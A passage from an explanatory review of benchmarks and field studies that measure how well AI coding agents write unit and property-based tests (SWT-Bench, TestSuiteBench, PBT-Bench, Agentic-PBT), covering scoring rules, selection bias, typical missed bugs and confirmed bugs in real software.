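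When the models saw the buggy code and had to expose the bug, coverage was no longer a reliable indicator. Mutation testing doesn't apply there because it needs tests that pass on the current code, which rules out the tests that have found the bug. An agent testing code it has just written is in the same situation, because nobody yet knows whether the code is right.

### Tests written from a bug report

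*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turned a benchmark for repairing code into one for testing it. Its 1,983 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a user's report of a problem, and must write tests that reproduce the problem. A set of tests succeeds if at least one meets the fail-to-pass condition and none fails after the developers' fix. The benchmark also reports change coverage, the share of lines altered by the fix that the new tests run and the existing tests did not.

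In 2024, SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for repairing code, reproduced more problems than methods designed for writing tests. An ideal combination of the four best methods would have solved 71% more tasks than the best one alone. Success at reproducing a particular bug did not correlate with success at fixing it, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

The newest scores for this kind of task come from *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). It removed tasks that its trial agents reproduced consistently, then tested agents on the remaining 619, which span ten programming languages. Claude Opus 5 met the fail-to-pass condition on 68% of them.

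Lu and colleagues then ran the same tests on 82,579 other patches (proposed changes to the code) that coding agents had produced for these tasks. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. The last column below gives the share of tasks on which an agent's tests met the fail-to-pass condition, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one.

| Model | Fail-to-pass | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes |
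|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

A suite that fails every patch would reject 100% of the wrong ones, so a high rejection rate alone is weak evidence of good tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also rejected half of the correct patches. The last column is a strict standard, since the average task has about 89 wrong patches and 45 correct ones, and a suite fails if it misjudges even one. The differences between the three models in that column are not statistically significant.

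Some of the mistakes are debatable. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error when the setting was empty, although the official tests don't. It therefore accepted some wrong patches and rejected about half of the correct ones. The bug report mentioned neither behaviour, so an agent could not have known which choice the benchmark would count as right.

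### Tests written from documentation alone

*TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models find bugs without a bug report, which would describe roughly where and how the program fails. Its 2,389 tasks come from 1,552 pull requests (changes submitted to a project) that fixed bugs in 482 GitHub projects. The model sees documentation of what certain functions should do and must write tests that expose any departure from it. It also sees the code in the white-box version, but not in the black-box version. The tests are scored by fail-to-pass.

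The best result on the full set was 7.5%, from GPT-5-mini in the white-box version. About 85% of that model's tests passed on the fixed program, and they ran 43% of the changed lines on average. The tests were usually valid and often reached the relevant code, but they rarely used an input that triggered the bug.

The paper's headline results are higher, at 16.06% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.27% for GPT-5-mini running in SWE-agent. These results probably come from a smaller set of 330 pull requests chosen for their good human-written documentation, since the percentages equal 53 and 57 out of 330. GPT-5-mini scored about 12% on that set without a scaffold, which suggests that exploring the project helped. With five attempts per task, the agent's score rose to 29.7%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

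The scores depend on the scoring rule and on the documentation agents are given. The paper's formula credits a pull request if at least one test exposes the bug, but its discussion of the results assumes that one wrong test spoils the whole suite. Extra tests can never lower the score under the formula, but they could under the other rule. Another AI agent wrote much of the documentation after reading the fixed version of the code. Liu and colleagues checked for leaks and found them in about 1% of pull requests. But in a black-box comparison on the smaller set, all six models did better with this documentation than with the developers' own, by 0.6 to 6.1 points, so agents would probably find fewer of these bugs with the documentation that most projects have.

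### Whole suites and planted faults

A good test suite should catch bugs that nobody has made yet as well as known ones. SWE-Mutation (Sun et al., 2026) gives the agent a reported problem and scores its suite on both reproducing that problem and catching planted faults. According to Lu and colleagues, the benchmark has 800 tasks in ten languages and 2,636 faulty versions, or about three per task. Its tests still centre on the reported problem.

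TestSuiteBench, from October 2026, requires much more. The agent receives a detailed specification of a command-line application, written in ordinary language, and must write a complete test suite without seeing the program. The benchmark has 165 applications, with an average of 74 planted faults each. Every fault violates one requirement, and at least one test in a reference suite catches it, so none is an equivalent mutant and a score of 100% is possible.

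Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 55.5% of the faults, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. The other four models each caught less than 40%. The tests were mostly correct, since 96% of those from Opus 5 and 94% of those from Astra passed on the reference program. A developer who ran such a suite would see hundreds of sensible tests pass and could easily overestimate how much the tests had checked.

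Egashira and colleagues looked at why tests missed some faults. One planted fault made a code-search tool ignore the second file it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search command with a single file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two files and caught it. Another fault made a program produce a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so it passed. The first test's input was too simple and the second's assertion was too loose, the same weaknesses as in the quicksort tests.

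When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about the specification doesn't explain the low scores. Increasing its reasoning effort from low to xhigh helped more, raising its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%. Its test suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites.

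Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, because programs that Opus 5 and Astra wrote from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests. That pass rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' fault-detection rate, because the benchmark's faults are deliberately narrow. For 73% of the faults, only one reference test catches the fault, out of a median of 679 tests per application. Ordinary bugs often break several things at once, which would make them easier to notice. The results are good evidence that agents leave many requirements unchecked, but they don't mean agents would miss 45% of the bugs in real programs.

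### Do tests written during a repair help?

The benchmarks above score tests as the agent's final output. In everyday use, agents more often write tests while fixing something, which raises the question of whether those tests help them succeed. Simply comparing solved and unsolved tasks can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their new tests an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.8 times on tasks they solved. The difference is probably due to agents working longer on hard problems rather than to any harm from testing.

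The experiment with changed prompts, described earlier, is more informative. The table shows how many of the 500 tasks each model solved with the original and changed prompts.

| Model | Prompt about new test files | Tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | encouraged | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | encouraged | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | discouraged | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
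| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | discouraged | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

Discouraging test files saved a great deal of computation and reduced the number of solved tasks only slightly, if at all. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 6.4 percentage points fewer solved tasks to 1.2 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a meaningful drop. Each model also had only one run per task under each prompt. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks under both prompts, but 27 of the tasks it solved under each prompt failed under the other.

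The effect may be small because agents used many of their tests to see what the program was doing, which they can do without creating a file. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more statements that print a value than assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such prints and five assertions per task. Agents given the discouraging prompt could also still run the project's existing tests.

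Another possibility is that the agents' own tests prevented mistakes that the benchmark doesn't catch, which would not change the number of solved tasks. A task counted as solved if the patch passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, which have gaps. *Probe to Generate* (2026) made altered versions of the developers' fixes and found that, in 77% of the tasks, at least one version with different behaviour still passed. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 71.8% to 56.8% with the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*.

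Tests may be more useful for deciding which repairs to trust. Mündler and colleagues kept a fix from SWE-agent only if it passed a test that the agent had written and that had failed before the fix. The fixes they kept were more than twice as likely to be correct as SWE-agent's fixes overall. But such a filter also discards correct fixes, as the many correct patches rejected in SWEPatchTest show.

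Training on test writing may also improve bug repair. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, on 1.9 billion tokens of repair work, then added examples of test writing, selected by how well the tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The share of tasks the model completed without any mistakes roughly tripled, and it fixed more bugs on three repair benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than from test writing in particular, because the first batch of added examples contained another 2 billion tokens.

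A test's usefulness also depends on whether it checks what the fix was supposed to change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code in real projects. Agents changed a test in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers reran 30 fixes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The accompanying tests could not have distinguished these two groups. Nearly half of the 30 fixes also changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

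## Can agents write property-based tests that expose planted bugs?

In the benchmarks described so far, an agent could do well with a few fixed inputs. A property-based test also needs a generator that reaches the inputs on which the program fails. Jing and colleagues built PBT-Bench, first published in May 2026 and revised in October, to measure whether agents can write such tests. It has 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with 365 planted bugs in total. The agent receives a faulty library, its documentation and its existing tests, and must write new tests that expose the bugs.

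### How the researchers chose and scored the bugs

A language model helped propose the bugs, and the researchers reviewed each one against a checklist. A suitable bug makes the library behave differently from its documentation, but all the existing tests still pass. According to the PBT-Bench website, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, each bug also lies at least two function calls below the public interface and would go unnoticed in a ten-minute code review. Random inputs from Hypothesis's default generators should almost never trigger the bug, so the agent has to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate.

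Most of the bugs are small slips. The largest group, 65 of the 365, consists of off-by-one errors and other mistakes at a boundary. Others invert a condition, use the wrong operator or swap two arguments. The researchers assigned each bug a difficulty level before they tested any model:

| Level | Bugs | What triggers the bug | Average share found by the eight original models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87 | an input that meets one condition, such as a range of values | 66% |
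| L2 | 184 | an input that meets several conditions at once | 60% |
| L3 | 94 | a sequence of calls, or a rule that links several functions | 51% |

One L3 bug is in tomlkit, a library for editing TOML configuration files. The bug appears when a file splits one table into three or more sections with other tables in between. The library then writes the merged table in the wrong place, and the output defines the same table twice. A test exposes the bug only if it generates a file with that structure, parses it and writes it out again.

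The documentation is the agent's only oracle. The agent can also read the source code, but if it copies expected results from there, it builds the bugs into its tests, as in the quicksort example.

Scoring applies the fail-to-pass rule to one bug at a time. The scoring program runs every test function on the library with all its bugs in place. It then reverses a single bug, leaves the others, and runs the tests again. One test that meets the rule is enough for credit. If problem i has bᵢ planted bugs and the agent finds fᵢ of them, its bug recall over the 100 problems is

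R = (1/100) × Σ fᵢ/bᵢ.

This rule favors narrow tests. Suppose a library has bugs A and B, and one broad test fails if either is present. When the program reverses only A, the test still fails because of B, and when it reverses only B, the test still fails because of A. The agent gets no credit for either bug, although a developer who ran the test would learn that something was wrong. The agent would get credit for both if it wrote a separate test for each.

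Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. A test that fails on every version of the library doesn't lower the agent's score, so a high score doesn't mean that a developer could trust the failures. There is no direct penalty for writing too many tests either, although GLM 5.1 once wrote 96 test functions for one problem and got no credit because scoring timed out.

### Results under two prompts

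In the open-ended prompt, the researchers told the agent to study the library and write a test that fails now and would pass after the issue is fixed. At the end, they added that there might be more than one issue and asked the agent to cover as many as possible.

In the second prompt, which we'll call the Hypothesis prompt, they told the agent to write the most comprehensive set of property-based tests it could derive from the documentation, and not to hunt for a particular bug or read the source code first. The prompt set a target of at least five test functions and 200 inputs per test, twice the Hypothesis default. It also listed types of property to look for, such as the round trip, in which decoding an encoded value must give back the original, and agreement between the library and a simple reference version that the agent writes itself.

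Eight models attempted every problem three times under each prompt, using the OpenHands scaffold. In July 2026, Jing and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.8, which made four attempts per problem under the Hypothesis prompt and two under the open-ended one. The table gives recall with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Hypothesis prompt | Difference in points |
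|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% ± 2.7 | 83.4% ± 3.3 | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% ± 3.6 | 81.2% ± 2.8 | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% ± 3.8 | 78.0% ± 3.5 | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% ± 4.3 | 72.1% ± 4.5 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% ± 4.7 | 62.8% ± 3.8 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% ± 3.8 | 61.0% ± 4.4 | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% ± 3.7 | 58.1% ± 4.9 | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% ± 2.9 | 54.3% ± 4.4 | +22.9 |
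| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% ± 3.8 | 42.1% ± 4.3 | −8.0 |

The changes for GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek could be due to chance, because their confidence intervals include zero. Grok does seem to have done worse with the Hypothesis prompt, and nobody has explained why. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 are too close to rank under that prompt. The table includes no OpenAI model because the researchers' setup for GPT-5.5 in Codex produced no test file in three trial runs.

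Sonnet's 77% under the open-ended prompt is surprisingly high. No agent used Hypothesis under that prompt, so Sonnet found most of the bugs with fixed examples, even though the researchers had designed the bugs for property-based testing. An agent that reads the documentation carefully can apparently often pick a triggering input by hand. The source code, which the open-ended prompt told Sonnet to inspect, may also have helped.

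Property-based and example-based tests partly complement each other. Sonnet's property-based tests found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of three attempts. Its example-based tests found another 30 by the same standard.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39% to 81%

Under the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 scored about as low as the weakest models in the table, even though it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems. It found every bug in only 12%. It usually stopped after writing two test functions, while Sonnet typically wrote eight.

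It found 36.6% of the 365 bugs, or about 1.3 per problem. Under the Hypothesis prompt, it found about three bugs per problem, writing 22 test functions for each problem on average. The share of problems in which it found at least one bug hardly changed, at 95%, so nearly all the improvement came from finding more bugs in libraries where it could already find one.

Opus seems to have followed the main instruction, to write a test that fails, almost literally. The request to cover as many issues as possible, which came later in the notes, had little effect. Other models treated the same prompt as a request for a longer list of tests. Jing and colleagues therefore rank models using only the Hypothesis prompt, and treat the difference in results between the prompts as a sign of how thoroughly a model responds to an open-ended request.

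A user who asked Opus 4.8 for a test that exposes a bug would usually get one, but in this experiment the agent usually left more than half of the bugs unfound. Someone who judges the agent by its response to such a short request might assume that it had also checked the rest of the library.

The result doesn't seem to depend much on the scaffold. With the Hypothesis prompt in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 reached 78.6% ± 3.3, and it tended to do poorly on the same problems as in OpenHands. Its recall on individual problems correlated at 0.79 between the two scaffolds, compared with 0.41 between Opus and Sonnet in the same scaffold.

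It is unknown whether a higher effort level would have kept Opus working longer. The researchers requested xhigh effort for some of the OpenHands runs, but the scaffold never passed the setting to the model. They first reported those runs as "maximum" effort and corrected this in the October version. A separate fault cut short 23 of the 400 Opus runs under the Hypothesis prompt. Jing and colleagues excluded those 23 runs. Counting them all as zero gives a recall of 76.5%, still almost twice the open-ended score.

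### Which part of the prompt made the difference?

The two prompts differ in so many ways that the main experiment can't show what caused the gain. Jing and colleagues therefore wrote a third, shorter prompt. It kept the instructions to use Hypothesis for every test, work from the documentation and cover the specification rather than hunt for a single bug. It left out the list of property types, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template. The table compares recall on the problems that each model attempted under all three prompts.

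| Model | Open-ended | Short Hypothesis prompt | Full Hypothesis prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

The short prompt produced essentially all of Opus 4.8's gain. The list and template added 0.2 points (confidence interval −3.4 to +3.7). Opus could already choose which kinds of property to test once the prompt told it to test everything. Qwen gained 17.8 points from the short prompt and another 6.7 from the full one, so advice about what to look for also helped. Neither step made a clear difference for Sonnet.

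DeepSeek did worse under the short prompt mostly because 22% of those runs produced no test file, usually because it tried to create the file with a malformed command. On the 42 problems where every run produced a file, it did no worse with the short prompt than with the open-ended one. The short-prompt runs for DeepSeek, Qwen and Sonnet took place months after their other runs and on different machines, so their rows are weaker evidence than the row for Opus.

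The experiment did not include a prompt asking for complete coverage with ordinary example-based tests. Jing and colleagues suspect that the instruction to cover the specification helped Opus most, since its problem was stopping early. If they are right, a prompt to "test every documented behaviour" might have raised its score almost as much without Hypothesis. The jump from 39% to 81% is good evidence that the prompt matters, but it doesn't show how much property-based testing contributed.

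A prompt's wording can affect recall even when the instructions stay the same. The researchers paraphrased each of the two original prompts twice and gave the new versions to Sonnet 4.6, with one attempt per problem. Its recall was 76% and 84% with the paraphrased Hypothesis prompts, compared with 83% originally. With the paraphrased open-ended prompts, it was 79% and 65%, compared with 77%. A paraphrase could lower Sonnet's recall as much as switching from the Hypothesis prompt to the open-ended one.

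### How the tests missed bugs

Agents often missed bugs because of the inputs they chose. In this invented example, a shop charges 500 cents per unit, or 450 for orders of 1,000 units or more. The pricing function gets the price wrong for an order of exactly 1,000.

```python
from hypothesis import assume, given
from hypothesis.strategies import integers

def unit_price(quantity):
    """Return 450 for orders of 1,000 or more, otherwise 500."""
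    return 450 if quantity > 1000 else 500    # should be >=

@given(integers(min_value=1, max_value=5000))
def test_with_filter(quantity):
    assume(quantity != 1000)    # avoid the boundary
    expected = 450 if quantity >= 1000 else 500
    assert unit_price(quantity) == expected

@given(integers(min_value=1, max_value=100))
def test_with_small_range(quantity):
    expected = 450 if quantity >= 1000 else 500
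    assert unit_price(quantity) == expected
```

Both tests calculate the right price, but neither can fail. In the first, the assume function makes Hypothesis discard inputs that don't meet the condition, and the only one it discards is the input that triggers the bug. The generator in the second test stops at 100.

Removing the filter from the first test would make the bug possible to find but still unlikely. If each generated input triggers a bug with probability q, the chance that n independent inputs include at least one trigger is

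1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the test chooses quantities uniformly from 1 to 5,000, q is 1/5,000, and 200 inputs find the bug only 4% of the time. If the agent notices the threshold in the documentation and generates quantities from 990 to 1,010, q is 1/21, and 200 inputs find the bug more than 99.9% of the time. Hypothesis doesn't choose numbers uniformly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Jing and colleagues sampled 160 missed bugs from runs under the Hypothesis prompt, 20 for each of the eight original models. In 31% of cases, the test filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% it generated inputs from the wrong range. In 21% the test expected the wrong result, and in 14% it used the faulty library to check the library's own output. A script assigned these categories from patterns in the test files and their results, so the shares are approximate.

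Sonnet 4.6 made the filter mistake with html5lib, a library that parses web pages. The bug appeared only when two values were equal, and Sonnet's test discarded every such case. GLM 5.1 was especially prone to this mistake, which accounted for 15 of its 20 sampled misses. A range can also be too wide. DeepSeek V3.2 tested a cache's expiry time with integers of any size, so the generator had almost no chance of producing the exact second at which the bug occurred. Jing and colleagues suggest warning agents not to filter out suspicious inputs, but they haven't tested whether that helps.

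Testing more inputs would help expose some bugs. For one problem in galois, a library for finite-field arithmetic, an agent's generator produced the right kind of polynomial, but 200 random tries didn't always include one that triggered the bug. The researchers suggest 1,000 or more inputs for such cases. If each input had a 0.1% chance of triggering the bug, going from 200 to 1,000 inputs would raise the chance of finding it from 18% to 63%.

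Only two of the 365 bugs were missed by all eight original models, meaning no model found them in at least two of three attempts under either prompt. One is the tomlkit bug described above. The other is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that work in both directions. Its update method should add new entries to the existing ones, but when the new entries come from another bidict, it replaces the existing ones. About 70% of default inputs expose this bug once a test makes that call. Agents missed it because they rarely passed that type of argument, so a better generator of ordinary values would not have helped.

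### How the selection of problems affects the scores

Before settling on the 100 problems, Jing and colleagues gave the candidates to two reference models with the open-ended prompt and dropped any that both models fully solved. This removes easy problems but also biases the comparison against the reference models.

Suppose three equally good models would each fully solve half of the candidate problems, and that their successes are independent. Two of them serve as the reference models, and the researchers drop the quarter of the candidates that both solve. Each reference model then solves only a third of the remaining problems, while the third model still solves half. The real bias is probably smaller, since the same problems tend to be easy for different models. It should mainly affect the open-ended scores, because the researchers used the open-ended prompt for the selection.

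The selection also makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Sonnet's 83% is its recall on a set without some of the easiest problems, so it would probably have scored higher on the original candidates. Jing and colleagues defend the filter on the grounds that it keeps the benchmark able to distinguish between models, and they recommend repeating it with stronger reference models as agents improve. That would keep the rankings useful, but scores from successive versions would not be comparable.

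Another objection is that a language model helped to invent the bugs, and it may favour mistakes that other language models are likely to check for. The researchers also kept only bugs that suit property-based testing. They reply that a person reviewed every problem and that the benchmark is meant to measure agents on the kind of bugs this technique is for. They accept that the bugs are not a representative sample of those in real software.

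To show that the planted bugs are at least realistic, they searched the histories of real projects for matches. Three planted bugs closely resemble ones that developers had already fixed, and two more break the same documented promise as a real bug, but in a different way. The best example is the tomlkit bug, where a script from an old bug report fails on the version with the original bug, passes on the repaired version, and fails again on the benchmark's faulty copy. Five matches out of 365 show that such bugs occur, but give little evidence of how common they are.

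Some of the planted bugs don't fit the benchmark's own description, which says default inputs should almost never trigger them. Default inputs trigger the bidict bug most of the time once a test makes the right call, and PBT-Bench's website acknowledges that default generators are enough for some L1 bugs. The researchers also discovered later that two of the libraries already contradicted their documentation before anyone altered them. An agent that exposes one of those real bugs gets no credit, because its test still fails after a planted bug is reversed.

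### Results for a newer model

Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, found a more serious problem with the benchmark in November. The benchmark's documentation sometimes states the planted bugs outright. An agent could learn about these bugs by reading it, which would inflate recall under any prompt. The researchers therefore used the libraries' own web pages to write new documentation for every problem.

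They then ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with two prompts. The first told the agent to write down properties from the documentation before it opened the source code. With this prompt, the agent found 321 of the 365 bugs (88%). The second was based on Agentic-PBT, the prompt that Maaz and colleagues had used to look for bugs in Python packages, and with it the agent found 309 (85%). The two sets of tests together found 342. If we treat the bugs as independent, two equally good prompts would differ by at least 12 bugs about 13% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the first prompt is better.

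Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had found 79% of all 365 bugs. Opus 5 is probably better, but the conditions were too different for a direct comparison. Shukla and colleagues gave the agent internet access, whereas Jing and colleagues had blocked it so that the agent couldn't look up the correct code. The new documentation, however, probably made the task harder. Opus 5 did well without the passages that gave bugs away, so the high scores don't depend on them.

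Opus 5's recall here is far above the 55.5% it scored on Egashira and colleagues' whole applications, but in PBT-Bench it could run the library and had fewer than four bugs to find per problem. Both of Shukla and colleagues' prompts also specified property-based testing, so nobody yet knows whether Opus 5, given an open-ended request, would stop after the first bug as Opus 4.8 did.

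## Do agents' property-based tests find bugs in real software?

Maintainers have confirmed dozens of bugs that agents found in widely used programs by writing property-based tests. It is harder to say how good agents are at finding them. On PBT-Bench, researchers can calculate recall because they planted all 365 bugs. Nobody knows how many bugs NumPy or PostgreSQL contains, so when an agent misses one, the miss doesn't appear in any result. Studies of real software therefore measure precision:

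precision = (reports of real bugs) / (all reports)

An agent that makes a single, correct report about a program with 100 bugs has 100% precision and 1% recall. Measuring precision also requires someone to decide which reports are real, and the result depends on who decides and how many reports they have already thrown out.

### From a prompt to an agent

*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool of this kind, Proptest-AI. It gives a language model the documentation of one Python function, asks for up to five properties, and then asks for a test of each. GPT-4 did best on 40 functions from ten libraries. About 42% of its tests ran without error and passed, and it wrote correct tests for 21% of the properties stated in the documentation. One faulty generator produced time intervals too large for Python to represent.

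Proptest-AI doesn't run the tests it produces. Its evaluation also treated the libraries as correct, so a test that exposed a real bug would have counted as a bad test.

Agentic-PBT, which Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, introduced, gives the whole job to a coding agent. It is a long prompt for Claude Code with six steps:

1. The agent works out whether its target is a module, a file or a function.
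2. It reads the code, the documentation and the places where other code calls the target.
3. It proposes properties, but only ones that the code claims to have in its documentation, comments or use.
4. It writes Hypothesis tests. If a generator can't cover every valid input without also producing invalid ones, the agent should leave some valid inputs out.
5. It runs the tests and judges each failure. It asks whether the failure happens consistently, whether a real caller could pass that input, and whether the code really claims the property. After a false alarm, it revises the test and tries again.
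6. It writes a report on each remaining failure, with the failing input, a script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a fix.

The agent also has to check that its passing tests aren't trivial. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed every error. Once it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

Revising tests after false alarms can also hide bugs. The prompt suggests narrowing the generator, and agents missed many of PBT-Bench's planted bugs because their tests filtered out the triggering inputs. Naziri and colleagues saw a milder case in PyTorch, a deep learning library. The agent reported that one function failed when given nothing to rearrange, but the finished test left out such calls, so the test alone would not have caught the bug.

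### How many of the 984 reports were real?

Maaz and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They chose 30 of the packages by hand, half of them from Python's standard library, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports at $5.56 each.

Opus 4.1 then scored all the reports with a rubric meant to remove obvious false alarms. The researchers drew 50 reports at random from the top 80% by score, and two researchers judged each report. They decided that 28 (56%) described real bugs and that 16 of those (32% of the sample) were also worth reporting to the maintainers.

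The 56% therefore applies only to the top-scoring four fifths of the reports. If the rubric worked at all, a smaller share of the bottom fifth were real bugs. If none were, the precision over all 984 reports would be 0.8 × 56%, or 45%. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 70%. The two judges, neither of whom could be an expert in all 100 packages, often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

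Maaz and colleagues used what they learned from this sample to write a second rubric. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 18 described real bugs. This helps a developer who wants to read just the best reports, but those 21 are only 2% of the total.

The researchers also sent the packages' maintainers five reports they found particularly interesting. Three led to merged fixes, and a fix for a fourth was awaiting a decision when they published. The agent found that a NumPy function for sampling from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution has only positive values. In its report, it suggested replacing negative samples with zero or drawing again, but Maaz and colleagues traced the error to an unstable calculation and rewrote the formula.

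The maintainers of python-dateutil rejected the fifth report. The agent had tested that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and for the Julian calendar the package returned 19 April 2480, which is a Friday in the modern calendar. But 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the modern one, which is a Sunday. The agent's report listed 5 May as the Orthodox date for that year, but the agent didn't recognize that the two dates were the same day. The test printed in the report also couldn't have failed, because it suppressed all errors, including its own failed assertions.

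### Ten programs in five domains

Python libraries are convenient to test because a test can call them directly. In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tried Agentic-PBT and Proptest-AI on ten programs, most of which take input written in a particular language, such as database queries or C code. For databases, compilers and system software, they supplied a short harness that runs the program and returns its output. The model had to write the generators, properties and oracles.

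The first comparison of the two tools covered 30 features of each program and used Claude Opus 5. Proptest-AI wrote 6,853 tests and Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352, at nearly the same cost. Two researchers then judged 30 distinct failures from each tool. Nine of Agentic-PBT's were real, compared with four of Proptest-AI's, a difference small enough to be chance. But Proptest-AI produced twice as many failures, so the estimated totals of real failures are close, at about 170 for Proptest-AI and 190 for Agentic-PBT. Running and revising the tests may therefore reduce the false alarms people have to read without exposing many more bugs.

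In the main bug hunt, Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 worked on 742 features. After each session, the researchers ran the resulting tests for an hour on new random inputs. Another agent discarded false alarms and merged repeated failures. A researcher then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. A duplicate in the table is a confirmed bug that someone outside the project had already reported.

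| Domain | Programs | Reported | New and confirmed | Duplicates | Rejected | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | JAX, PyTorch | 50 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Language model servers | vLLM, SGLang | 66 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB | 32 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| System software | OpenSSH, cronie | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
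| Total | | 180 | 65 | 44 | 3 | 68 |

Developers had fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs. They accepted 109 of the 112 reports they had judged, or 97%, but that rate reflects both the agent and the filtering. Nine of the 30 failures were real, which is a better guide to what a developer would see without the filtering. However, those 30 included failures that appeared only after the agent had finished, so it could not judge them.

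The model may have read about some of the duplicate bugs during training and remembered them. Naziri and colleagues therefore counted a previously reported bug only if its first public report came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. For Opus 5, this was May 2026. If a report was older, they repeated the session with Opus 4.8, and the bug could count only if that model also found it and the report came after its cutoff of January 2026. The agents also had no access to the web or to the programs' change histories.

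Given these precautions, the agent is unlikely to have recalled the 44 duplicates from memory. They are also good evidence that it finds problems other people care about. The rate of discovery is harder to interpret because the researchers chose some of the features from pull requests that had fixed earlier bugs, and such features may be more error-prone than average.

### A scheduled job that runs on the wrong day

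One of the tests concerns cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs on a schedule. Each line of its configuration file, the crontab, starts with five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk means "every", and */2 means every second value. The agent's generator produced the following fields, among many others:

```
* * * * */2
```

The last field counts Sunday as day 0 and selects days 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the job should run every minute on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

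The test writes the line to a file and runs cronnext, a companion program that lists when a job will run in a given period. The agent wrote the oracle, a 92-line Python model of the crontab manual. The test passes if the model and cronnext list exactly the same times.

The failing period starts at 01:46:40 UTC on Sunday, 9 September 2001 and lasts 80,000 seconds, ending exactly at midnight. The model lists every minute from 01:47 to 23:59. Cronnext lists those and also 00:00 on Monday, when the job shouldn't run.

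To find this bug, the agent needed both a generator that combines steps with valid ranges and an oracle that encodes what the fields mean. If the agent had misread the manual when it wrote the 92-line model, the comparison would have produced a false alarm.

Some documented behaviour is much harder to check, because the program doesn't show what it did. The crontab manual defines which lines are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't print how it has read a line. The agent's test got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, followed by the line in question. An error then meant that cronie had read the line as another setting.

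### Why specialised fuzzers find different bugs

Compilers and databases already have specialized fuzzers. Naziri and colleagues ran each tool for 12 hours on 20 processor cores and compared how many code branches it reached.

| Program | Best specialised fuzzer | Agentic-PBT's coverage relative to that fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| GCC and Clang | MetaMut | 73% to 79% |
| PostgreSQL | SQLancer | 85% |
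| PyTorch | FlashFuzz | about 110% |

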